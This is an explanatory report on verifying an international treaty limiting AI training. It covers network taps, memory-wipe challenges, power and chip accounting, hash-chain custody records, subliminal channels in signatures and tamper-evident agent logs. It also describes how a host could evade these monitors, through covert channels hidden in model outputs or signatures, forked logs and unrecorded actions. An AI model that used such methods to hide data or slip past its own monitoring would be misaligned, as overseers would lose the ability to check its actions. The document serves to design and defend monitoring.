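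A processor that B trusts hashes the packets' contents, and only these hashes go to the inspectorate. State A gets a copy of the hashes through a splitter and compares it with its own calculation. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information.

State A stores the contents behind the hashes. Later, B picks some hashes at random, and A has to feed the matching data into a secure audit environment on its own site, where computers re-execute the declared work. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

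1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of discovering that one record in a thousand is false, however large the data centre is.

Taps at the boundary would reveal little about A's three extra weeks of training, because nearly all the relevant traffic stays between chips inside the data centre. But the company has to use the model eventually. If the company serves customers from the same data centre, B can challenge a few of the model's answers, and re-running the declared checkpoint would not reproduce them. If A moves the model elsewhere, A has to explain a terabyte of data crossing the tap. Either way, the taps would expose the substitution, though possibly long after the violation.

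To record the training itself, inspectors would have to tap the much faster connections between chips or between chips and storage. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, while optical taps inside would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% and would probably have to record only a sample of the traffic. Measuring only the amount and rate of traffic, which MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* distinguishes from reading its content, would be less intrusive. It could reveal that chips were exchanging unusual volumes of data, but couldn't link a particular file to them.

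The model's own answers are the largest known gap in the design. Re-execution does not always reproduce the original output exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations can vary. If auditors tolerate small differences, a host can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case of about 40 megabits per second for 200,000 fully occupied chips whose outputs the host controls completely. At that rate, the host could send out a model the size of State A's in less than three days. Exact re-execution would close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes the calculations repeatable in a large production model. The design also assumes that no data can leave by another route, so it needs guards, cabling inspections, and defences against signals sent by radio or through power lines.

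Ordinary network taps are mature products. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic. The treaty version is still a design, which Cankaya and colleagues have tested in a software simulation but not in hardware. The engineering firm Amodo is piloting a combination of taps and re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

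### Timed memory challenges

Taps record what passes through a cable but not what remains in a machine. To check what remains, inspectors can request data from a randomly chosen place in the machine's memory and time the response.

Inspectors can test whether a server holds the file its host says it holds by timing the server's reply. A server can read its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, whereas fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. A fast enough reply therefore indicates that the data is in the server's own memory. The inspectors' clock has to be very close to the machine to measure such a small difference, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that could distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

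The other use is to show that a machine holds nothing except what inspectors have put there. The inspectorate supplies a random starting value, and the machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from it. Inspectors then ask for numbers from random locations. A cheating host might keep its secret file and recalculate the missing numbers when asked, so the method makes each number depend on a long series of earlier ones. It works if

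hashes a cheater can compute before the deadline < hashes needed to rebuild a missing number.

Amodo has tried this on real hardware, in a trial that samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The server's main processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, so a cheater could compute about 40,900 within the one-millisecond deadline, but the engineers set the method to require at least 65,536.

The engineers first filled more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached drive. They then used speeds measured on a server with H200 chips to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. With 15 terabytes of disks, it could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes. The inspectors also have to wipe all connected machines at the same time,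 or the host could move its data from one to the next.

For this test, State B has to trust its own clock, know how much memory each machine contains, and be sure that no hidden machine can answer in time, but it doesn't have to trust State A's chips. State A has to tolerate the interruption and the presence of B's probe. A small amount of memory always remains unwiped because the wiping program needs memory to run.

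A memory challenge doesn't show what the machine did last week, but it is more useful when combined with taps. If B demanded a full wipe, including disks, on the day A's run reached the limit, A would have to reload the checkpoint from outside to continue training, and the tap would record a terabyte coming in. So far, only the wiping has reached laboratory experiments, and nobody has tested the combination against a determined host.

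### The host's logs, power meters and chip counts

The easiest approach starts with the host's own training log. State B has no reason to believe it, but can compare it with physical quantities that are harder to fake. Even at their full theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s need 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the log records a 40-day run, either the log is wrong or more chips took part.

Electricity use is a second check, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. If B's meter shows 167 days of heavy use and the training log ends after 145, A has to account for the other 22. A may reply that the chips were answering customers' questions. Cankaya's draft suggests comparing the hardware's capacity with the work it produced, so three weeks of answers should have left a matching volume of hashed traffic at the taps. The draft leaves this accounting to other researchers, who had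 not yet published their work.

Power use may also help show what the chips were doing. In a demonstration the draft describes, Hausenloy and Li used a language model to judge from power, temperature and similar readings whether chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was. Under a treaty, State B would want such readings from its own sensors, since the host's software could alter the chips' own readings.

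State B needs to trust only its meters and the chip count, and A reveals little by allowing them. But these measurements can't identify a file. Two models of the same size that train on the same number of tokens use about the same amount of power, so A could still hand over the checkpoint of one and use the other. Power meters and computer logs are everyday products, but their use as treaty evidence is still a research topic. Power analysis is one of Amodo's current projects.

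### Chips that nobody monitors

If State A trains its model in a data centre that State B does not know about, State B cannot collect snapshots, hashes or meter readings. A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the system fails if a government and its companies can build secret data centres. Cankaya agreed, and called tracking chips a very important problem that is outside the draft's scope and probably more political than technical. Another reader warned that monitoring could make the problem worse, because developers would have a reason to move serious work to unmonitored hardware if monitoring slowed their machines or restricted the software they could run.

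The main reply is to apply custody rules to the chips themselves. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Monitors would count the chips there and follow them through cutting and packaging to the buyer. If any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. A directory would list the owner of every chip, and inspectors would check it by asking to see chips with randomly chosen serial numbers. Other states might also find undeclared large data centres by their heavy use of power and cooling.

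This would work best for chips that haven't been made yet. By 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, and governments may be unable to find some of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) pessimistically assumes that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would require inspectors to cover small sites too. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

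Shavit points out that the number of unmonitored chips determines the smallest violation that inspectors can reliably detect, so the chip directory would have to be very accurate. If State A owned a million chips and the directory missed 2% of them, those 20,000 chips could complete the forbidden run in 167 days while State A's declared data centres passed every inspection.

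## Documented handling of digital evidence

A custody record lists who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. In a chemical inspection, it consists of forms, labels, seal numbers and the countersigned list of samples. Someone who doubts a result can trace the sample from the laboratory back to the tank it came from and question each person named in the record.

A custody record shows less about a file than about a physical sample. Only one person at a time can hold a sample bottle, so a complete list of holders shows that nobody else had it, whereas someone can copy a file and leave the original in place. A digital custody record can show that the analysts received exactly the file originally captured, but not that the file came from the right machine or that no other copies exist.

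### Hash chains, Merkle trees and timestamps

On paper, numbered pages in a bound book make it hard to remove or replace an entry. The digital equivalent is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Digital signatures on each entry take the place of handwritten ones.

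Suppose the recorder in State A's data centre captures the declared checkpoint on day 145, when the run reaches the compute limit, and inspectors analyse it two weeks later. A custody record for it might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Day and time | Event | Hash of the evidence | Hash of previous entry | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145, 09:00 | Recorder captures checkpoint | c41e | none | devices of A and B |
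| 2 | 145, 11:30 | A's custodian moves it to sealed storage | c41e | 8b07 | custodian, B's inspector |
| 3 | 160, 10:00 | Custodian copies it into the secure audit environment | c41e | 52fa | custodian, B's inspector |
| 4 | 161, 16:00 | Agreed program counts the weights and re-executes one segment | c41e (file), 90d3 (results) | e6b1 | devices of A and B |
| 5 | 162, 12:00 | Both sides sign the verdict | 90d3 | 1c9d | heads of both teams |

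The checkpoint's hash is the same in the first four entries, so the program analysed the file that the recorder captured. Third states can check this without seeing the weights. If somebody later changes the time in entry 2, that entry's hash is no longer 52fa and doesn't match the hash recorded in entry 3. To hide the change, they have to rewrite every later entry and need the secret keys of everyone who signed those entries.

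The last entry is the weak point because no later entry contains its hash, so an outside party has to keep a copy of the latest hash. That hash also depends on all the earlier entries, so State B can detect a later change to any of them by writing down one 64-character number.

A training run produces far more than five entries, and A may want to reveal one without showing B the rest. For this, engineers use a Merkle tree. A program hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄,

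root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

If B already has the root, A can prove that the third record belongs to the set by sending B the record along with h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). B recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches. The proof takes two hashes for four records and 20 for a million.

The times in the table come from clocks that somebody controls. To issue a trusted timestamp, an outside service receives a hash of the record, adds the time and signs both, which shows that the record existed by then. To show that the record isn't older than its stated time, its writer can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that State B published that morning. A timestamp on entry 1 would prevent A from inventing a checkpoint after B's accusation, but it would not show that training stopped.

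### Simmons and the treaty sensors

Long before anyone proposed inspecting AI, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on records that two rivals could both trust. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, a monitoring state would place sensors on the host's territory. The monitor fears that the host will alter the readings before they arrive, while the host fears that the sensors will also send other information.

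*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes authentication without secrecy. The sensor adds something the monitor expects, such as 16 zero bits after a 48-bit reading, and encrypts the whole message. If the monitor decrypts the message and finds the zeros, it accepts the reading as genuine. A forger inventing an encrypted message without the key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing them.

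The host must also be able to read the message. An ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that had the key could forge readings. The monitor could release each key after the message had gone out, but until then the host would have to trust the monitor. Public-key cryptography uses different keys for encryption and decryption. The host gets the decryption key in advance and can read every message before forwarding it, but it can't create one.

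This satisfies the host and the monitor but not a third party. The monitor knows its sensor's key and could fabricate a reading that shows a nuclear test, so the host could dismiss a genuine reading as a fabrication. Simmons (1988) solved this in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* by linking two or more authentication channels in a chain. In effect, each party contributes a channel with its own secret, and a reading counts only if it passes every check.

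Simmons concluded that each party then needs to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody has to hide any of the data, a successful forgery requires all the parties to collude, and the record can convince an arbiter. One party also cannot spoil the evidence for the others. If the host published its own secret to discredit the readings, the monitor's channel would still protect them.

The solution assumes that the sensors work and that cheating consists of forging, changing or replaying their data. Under those assumptions it suits States A and B well, so entries 1 and 4 in the table carry signatures from both sides' devices. If B produced a log of three extra weeks of training that lacked the signature of A's device, other states would have good reason to doubt it.

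### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also discovered that the authentication could carry secret messages. In the simplest version, the monitor tells the host that the sensor has one encryption key, but the sensor has two. Messages encrypted with either key decrypt to the same reading, so the host sees what it expects. The monitor checks which key the sensor used and learns one extra bit, 0 for the first key and 1 for the second. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because the host can see every message without detecting the channel.

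Digital signatures have room for much more. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer chooses a new random number r for each message m and computes a signature of two numbers, x and y, such that

x = ωʳ mod p

m = u·x + r·y mod (p − 1).

Here u is the signer's secret key, p is a public prime number, ω is a public base, and "mod" means taking the remainder after division. Outsiders can't tell whether r is random, so the signer can use a hidden message as r. An accomplice who knows u can recover the message by solving the second equation for r.

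In a small example, p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 6. To hide the number 7 in a signature on the message 9, the signer computes x = 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. The matching y is 15, because 6·17 + 7·15 = 207, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 22. The host sees the message 9 with the signature (17, 15), which passes the public check. The accomplice uses u = 6 to recover the 7. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

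Accounts of the discovery of subliminal channels differ. In 1985 Simmons traced the problem to test-ban monitoring, but *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) begins with a 1978 proposal that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of those silos. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports a reader's doubts about this account, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) thought the trick would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice.

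By 1998, the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. A signing device that B had installed in A's data centre would therefore need about 40 billion signatures to leak A's one-terabyte checkpoint, which would take more than 1,200 years at one signature per second. But it could leak a 256-bit secret key in two signatures. State A could insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, so that the device could not hide data in its choice of signature.

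### Authentication on the test-ban network

The International Monitoring System of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already operates stations around the world, although the treaty has not entered into force. A Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. Public-key authentication suits a treaty with many members because every member can check the data without being able to forge it.

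Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the resulting system. The equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intrusion, and stations that send continuous waveforms include the switch's state in the same data stream. A security token at the station generates the secret key. The station signs each block of data, and the International Data Centre and national centres check the signature. If a signature fails the check, the International Data Centre doesn't use the data to detect events.

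Instructions to the stations need signatures as well. Otherwise, someone could order a calibration to stop a sensor from recording at a chosen moment, without altering its data. An AI recorder would need the same protection for commands that change what it records or how often.

The network uses signatures, but its analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those from other stations. If somebody tampered with the ground around a seismometer, the station would correctly sign misleading data, and only such comparisons could expose it. Power meters and chip counts could provide a similar check in a data centre.

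### Signing models and publishing the signatures

Developers already sign AI models, though mainly to protect people who download them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) adapts Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software, to models. The publisher logs in to an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links this identity to a new key. The publisher signs the model's hash and submits the signature to a public log called Rekor.

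Rekor is a transparency log, a public list whose operator may only add entries. When someone submits an entry, Rekor returns a Merkle proof that the list contains it. The idea comes from website security, where such logs followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, which issued website certificates. A transparency log doesn't prevent someone from signing a malicious model under a stolen identity, but the identity's real owner can find the entry and object.

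Almost all the time needed to hash and sign a file is spent reading it. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a one-terabyte file, the size of State A's checkpoint, in about 13 minutes. Hashing all the files of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest real model they tried, took 32 minutes. Signing and logging added about half a second. Developers who save a checkpoint every few hours could sign each one, but few sign their models at present. Fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, used an older signing method that the site offered.

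Signing and logging a model ensures that everyone gets the same version under a given name. These steps don't show what the model does or how the publisher made it. Under a treaty, A could log just the hash to commit to which file it means by "the finished model".

### Tamper-evident logs

Several prototypes from 2026 apply hash chains to the actions of AI systems and to audits. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small program that records the steps leading to a conclusion, from the source document to the human who approved the result. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds. In a test, the program detected all 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings, as the mathematics of the chain requires. But Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could change a record and recompute the entire chain without detection, unless an outsider held its latest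 hash.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses this weakness for AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions with software tools. For each action, the recorder logs what the model proposed, which safety rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It groups the events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and publishes a hash on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator controls.

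They switched on the protections one at a time to see what each contributed. In a log of 10,000 events, the hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed those at the end. The Merkle trees detected those too. The researchers could detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log, only by comparing the versions with the published hashes. The full system took about 48 microseconds per event. With batches of 100, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain.

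A treaty may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an agreed timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler, and that a blockchain is most useful when the parties haven't already chosen a neutral intermediary. Negotiators can name one in the treaty, although rivals may disagree about who is neutral.

A computer may also crash before it has saved an entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) tested a logging program that gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt shows whether the program waited for the computer to confirm that the record was in permanent storage. If the program didn't wait, a crash could erase the record. Waiting increased the median response time from 142 microseconds to 16 milliseconds and reduced the program's capacity from 27,000 requests per second to about 240.

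This matters when the host has a motive to lose data. If every receipt were marked "not yet stored", State A could cut the power and blame the missing records on an accident. If each of State A's 20,000 chips produced one record per second, a program like Beshane's could not confirm each record individually. State A could instead save the records in batches once a second, so that a crash would destroy only the last second's records.

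### Evidence that changes before anyone preserves it

Hashing works well for a file that stays the same, but a running AI system changes constantly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt a rule from ordinary computer forensics that investigators should start with the evidence that disappears fastest. Their order begins with the chips' working memory, which the system may overwrite within a single request. Next are the full text that the model received, including any retrieved documents, and network traffic in transit. Logs and document collections last longer, and checkpoints and training data are the most stable.

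The evidence that lasts longest is often the hardest for outsiders to reach, because the developer holds it. An inspector who arrived a week after State A's run ended would probably find the checkpoints still there, but would depend on A for access. The inspector could learn what had been in the chips' working memory only if a recorder had been operating during the run.

A company may also update or withdraw a model between an incident and the investigation. In the invented case of the financial adviser, the regulator preserves the answers and the version name that the provider reported, then learns that the provider has already changed the model. A provider can use the same version name for new weights. If the provider had deposited a hash for every version, the regulator could at least check whether a file handed over later was the old model.

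Investigators have to take dated snapshots of document collections, settings and an agent's memory, and hash each snapshot. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer their procedure as a first draft that nobody has evaluated across a set of real investigations, and they list custody of changing AI evidence as an unsolved problem.

### Stolen keys, missing events and rival versions

A thief who obtains a signing key can create new entries and backdate them. The test-ban network publishes lists of when each station's certificate was valid, but these help only if an outside timestamp shows whether a signature came before or after the theft. Sigstore reduces the risk because the publisher no longer needs the key after signing, but thieves can still target the publisher's account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face.

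State A can order its company to sign without stealing the company's key, and the signature will be just as valid as one given willingly. Simmons's arrangement protects against this because A cannot make B's device sign. Compulsion can also threaten the host's secrets. In the *Agent Flight Recorder*, an operator can release the key to one event without exposing the others, but anyone who obtains the master key for a batch can read the whole batch. A treaty would have to specify which keys inspectors may demand.

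Signatures and hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an action bypasses the recorder, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest running the recorder in hardware with attestation, but State B would then have to trust that hardware.

A host can also keep two complete logs and show a different one to each audience. State A might give State B a log that ends on day 145 and give its own regulator one that ends on day 167, and both would pass verification. The remedy is for A to send the latest hash to B, the inspectorate and several other states on a fixed schedule, and for them to compare what they received. Each recipient should sign a receipt for each hash, so that B can't later deny receiving it. A late or missing hash would also be a reason to ask questions.

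### Signatures that must last for decades

Arms control disputes can last for years, as the dispute over uranium particles from Iran has. If someone learns to forge a scheme's digital signatures during a dispute, the old signatures lose their value as evidence because they could be recent forgeries.

In July 2026, HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard meant to resist future quantum computers, failed in this way. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the designers withdrew the scheme the next day.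 Nobody had deployed it, so no archive of evidence depended on it.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US agencies announced in December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though without "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies didn't identify the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's accompanying guidance that two widely used signature methods, ECDSA with the P-256 curve and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure because earlier NSA guidance already preferred the same alternatives.

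Sigstore uses P-256 by default, and Beshane's receipts use Ed25519. If Valsorda is right, some of the newest AI custody prototypes rely on signatures that a well-funded state might be able to forge.

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, stated on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. This supports using ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, for new records. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the statement names no algorithms and gives no technical details, and distinguishes Anthropic's published research from the discoveries the government has kept secret. An inspectorate choosing a signature scheme for the next 20 years would have to do so without knowing what those discoveries are.

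It would be prudent to sign each record with two unrelated schemes, so that a forger has to break both. The inspectorate should also renew its archive while the old scheme is still secure, by hashing each record together with its signatures and timestamps and having a timestamping service sign the hash with a newer scheme. This preserves the evidence that the old signatures existed before anyone could forge them. But a state that secretly discovered an attack could exploit it for years before others knew they had to renew.

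Storing copies of a hash with several parties provides a second defence against forgery. If several states stored the root hash of State A's custody record in 2026, someone who could forge every signature in 2046 would still need to construct a different record with the same hash. That would require breaking SHA-256, and none of the doubtful algorithms in the NSA guidance that Valsorda quotes is a hash function.

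## Retained duplicates and who may hold a copy

A retained duplicate is a portion or copy of the evidence kept in case others want to test a finding again. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host keep part of every sample so that an accused state has something to analyse for itself. Chemists can also return to the stored portion if the first laboratory's instrument turns out to have been faulty or if they develop a better method.

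Chemical inspectors take the sample away, so the host needs a duplicate for its own protection. With AI evidence, the inspectorate usually needs the protection instead. After State B's experts analyse State A's checkpoint, A still has it and can repeat the test at any time. If A later loses the file, B has no copy to test. The difficult question is therefore whether B, or anyone else outside A, should hold one.

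### The case for perfect copies

A chemical sample runs out after a few tests. Portions of a badly mixed liquid can differ, some compounds break down in storage, and a laboratory can't examine the particles on a swipe after dissolving it for bulk analysis.

Unlike a physical sample, a checkpoint can be copied exactly any number of times, and running the model doesn't wear out its weights. Disks do fail, but the owner can detect the damage with a hash and replace the file from another copy. Two laboratories can also confirm that they hold the same two-terabyte file without sending it to each other, by each computing its SHA-256 hash and comparing the 32-byte results.

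A host can sometimes recreate a file it has lost. Suppose State A saved 1,000 checkpoints during its 145-day run and has lost number 500. If it still has number 499 and the training transcript, it can rerun the training steps between them, which would take its 20,000 chips about three and a half hours. If the result matches the hash A deposited at the time, the reconstruction is exact. This works only if the training is reproducible bit for bit.

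### The case against

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can run the model and remove its safeguards through further training, whereas a few millilitres of waste water can reveal what a factory makes but can't be used to make it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the observation that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. One careless holder of a duplicate could make them public.

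A treaty that gave foreign inspectors a duplicate of a model would have to make an exception to existing government export restrictions. According to Khawam, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States.

Copying also leaves no trace in the file, and the only record of it may be on a computer that the copier controls. Taking five millilitres from a sealed bottle, by contrast, breaks the seal and lowers the level. The OPCW can account for the material that laboratories send back, but if B returns a disk with A's checkpoint on it, A still doesn't know whether B kept a copy.

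Holding a duplicate is a risk for B too. If A's weights leak, everyone who had a copy becomes a suspect, and none of them can prove their innocence because the copies are identical. A could mark each copy by changing a few unimportant digits, so a leaked file could be traced to its source, but the marked copies would no longer match the deposited hash. A could supply a list of the changes so analysts could undo them, but a thief with the list could also erase the mark.

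Duplicates also make other monitoring harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could monitor every running copy of a model if strong security kept the weights inside a closely watched data centre. Someone could start an unmonitored copy from any duplicate stored elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights against theft among the measures that need early development because they aren't ready.

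### Weights, logs and audit artifacts

These arguments apply with different force to each kind of evidence.

| Question | Model weights | Training log | Audit artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are copies identical? | Yes, unless someone compresses or converts them | Yes, but the host may have written two versions | Yes |
| Does testing use the evidence up? | No | No | Yes, for secret test prompts |
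| What can someone do with a stolen copy? | Run the model | Learn how the developer trains | Prepare a model for the tests |
| Can the owner limit the harm? | Hardly | Yes, by showing selected entries | Yes, by writing new prompts |

Copying weights has greater benefits and dangers than copying training logs or audit artifacts. But if the developer has already published the weights, the host gives away nothing by letting inspectors keep a copy.

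A training log contains trade secrets, even though nobody can run it as a model. The settings, hardware failures and loss curve would help a rival train its own model. Revealing only single entries with a Merkle proof can reduce this risk. The secrets also lose value as training methods improve, so it is quite plausible that a host would let a full log go abroad after a few years. A full training transcript needs the same protection as the weights because it contains the checkpoints.

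Test prompts, unlike most digital evidence, can be used up. Once the host's engineers have seen them, they can train the model to pass, so a second test with the same prompts shows very little. The inspectorate could divide the prompts into portions, much as chemists divide a sample. For example, it could write 1,000 prompts and deposit their hashes, use 500 in the first test, give the host copies of those, and keep the other 500 for a retest. Both sides can keep signed copies of the scores, which are harmless. The model's outputs are harder to share, since an answer that demonstrates a dangerous ability may be dangerous to copy.

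### How much storage a duplicate needs

At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. A run with 1,000 checkpoints therefore produces 2 petabytes, which fit on 67 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

That is enough to test the model at each stage but not to rerun its training. To rerun it, the host also needs the optimizer data, which are running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to change each weight. A common method stores two averages and a more precise copy of each weight, at four bytes each, which adds 12 bytes per weight and brings the total to 14 terabytes per checkpoint, or 14 petabytes for the run. State A's model is half the size, so its complete checkpoints take up 7 petabytes. Its 33 trillion training tokens add about 132 terabytes at four bytes per token.

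This is a modest amount of storage for a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. A could reduce it by keeping only every tenth checkpoint and recreating the others on request, which would take at most about 31 hours of computing. The inspectorate needs much less storage, since the hashes of all 1,000 checkpoints fill 32 kilobytes.

Records of a model's use can take up far more space than records of its training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft, uses the example of 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If each request and its answer together took up 10 kilobytes, the host would have to store 170 terabytes a day, or 62 petabytes a year. A long retention period would therefore be much more expensive under a treaty that bans certain uses than under one that only limits training.

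### The host keeps the file and the inspectorate keeps the hash

The arrangement Cankaya's draft uses for network taps exposes the host least. The inspectorate holds only hashes, and no copy of the files, even an encrypted one, is kept outside the host's site. One of the draft's sample rules would require developers to lodge commitments to all checkpoints, and to the training data used between them, with at least one independent body.

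Inspectors can re-examine a retained duplicate with newer software, so a host that wants to hide something has to guess which tricks future software will detect.

The inspectorate can't retest anything unless the host cooperates. Under the draft, a missing or mismatched file fails the challenge outright, while a re-execution that gives a different result leads to an investigation, since the cause could be technical. But even a strict rule can't recover a missing file, and a host might accept the penalty to avoid revealing what the file contains.

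Routine requests can show whether the host still has its archive. If A had deleted 50 of its 1,000 checkpoints, a request for 50 chosen at random would include at least one of the missing files about 93% of the time. If A had deleted only the one checkpoint that incriminated it, the same request would include that file 5% of the time. Random requests can therefore expose a neglected archive but will usually miss a targeted deletion, so B should also ask for the files that matter most, such as the last checkpoint before the limit.

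B also has to know which hash belongs to which file. In the simplest version of the draft, the taps hash slices of network traffic without detecting where a file begins or ends, so the host supplies a manifest, an index of what each range of hashes contains. Without one, B would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of catching a complete file. The computers in the secure audit environment would expose a false manifest when they opened the slices and found something else.

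### Camera recordings under seal in Iran

The closest real case of a host storing evidence for an inspectorate comes from Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, IAEA cameras monitored sites such as workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the agreement's monitoring rules. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title, describes the compromise that followed. The equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran and the inspectors would not see them for the time being.

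The sealed recordings were meant to preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account of what happened to the things they monitor. The IAEA (2022) hoped to use them to reconstruct the missing period if Iran returned to the agreement.

The arrangement soon proved weak, because the recordings would evidently last only as long as Iran wanted them to. In May 2021 the two sides agreed to continue for another month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding but would keep the data for up to a month. When that month was over, Iran didn't reply to the IAEA's letter, and the inspectors had only informal indications that the cameras were still running. They also needed access for maintenance, because the agency services equipment at least every three months if it doesn't regularly send data to Vienna.

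On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack hit the centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

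Iran and the IAEA each had a suspicion that the other could not dispel. Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* reports an unnamed Iranian official's explanation that the attack had destroyed the storage device. Khera's (2021) *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* reports that when a reporter asked IAEA head Rafael Grossi whether the device could have vanished that way, he replied, "We have doubts about that". Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras. Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that Grossi rejected this and offered to let Iran examine the cameras in the presence of IAEA officials.

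In September 2021 Iran and the IAEA agreed to keep new storage media in Iran under both their seals, but the IAEA still could not enter the Karaj workshop. It installed replacement cameras there in December, but by then it could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

In June 2022 Iran had the remaining monitoring equipment from the 2015 agreement removed, including 27 cameras. Inspectors stored it on site under IAEA seals, and the cameras' recordings also stayed in Iran. By then Iran had been withholding the footage for more than a year, which the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) described as a pressure tactic. The IAEA warned that the recordings might still be useful if the cameras were back within three to four weeks, but they were not. In 2023 the IAEA concluded that, even if it obtained the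 recordings, it would have to check that they were intact, complete and accurate, and could not restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges.

As far as the published reports show, nobody broke the seals, but the IAEA never got to view the recordings, and they became less useful as the gap after them grew. Inspectors had stored recordings at the Tehran Research Centre and at workshops in Isfahan. Three years later, in June 2025, military attacks hit the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan, according to the IAEA (2025). It is unclear what happened to the recordings. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency can provide no information on how many centrifuges Iran now has.

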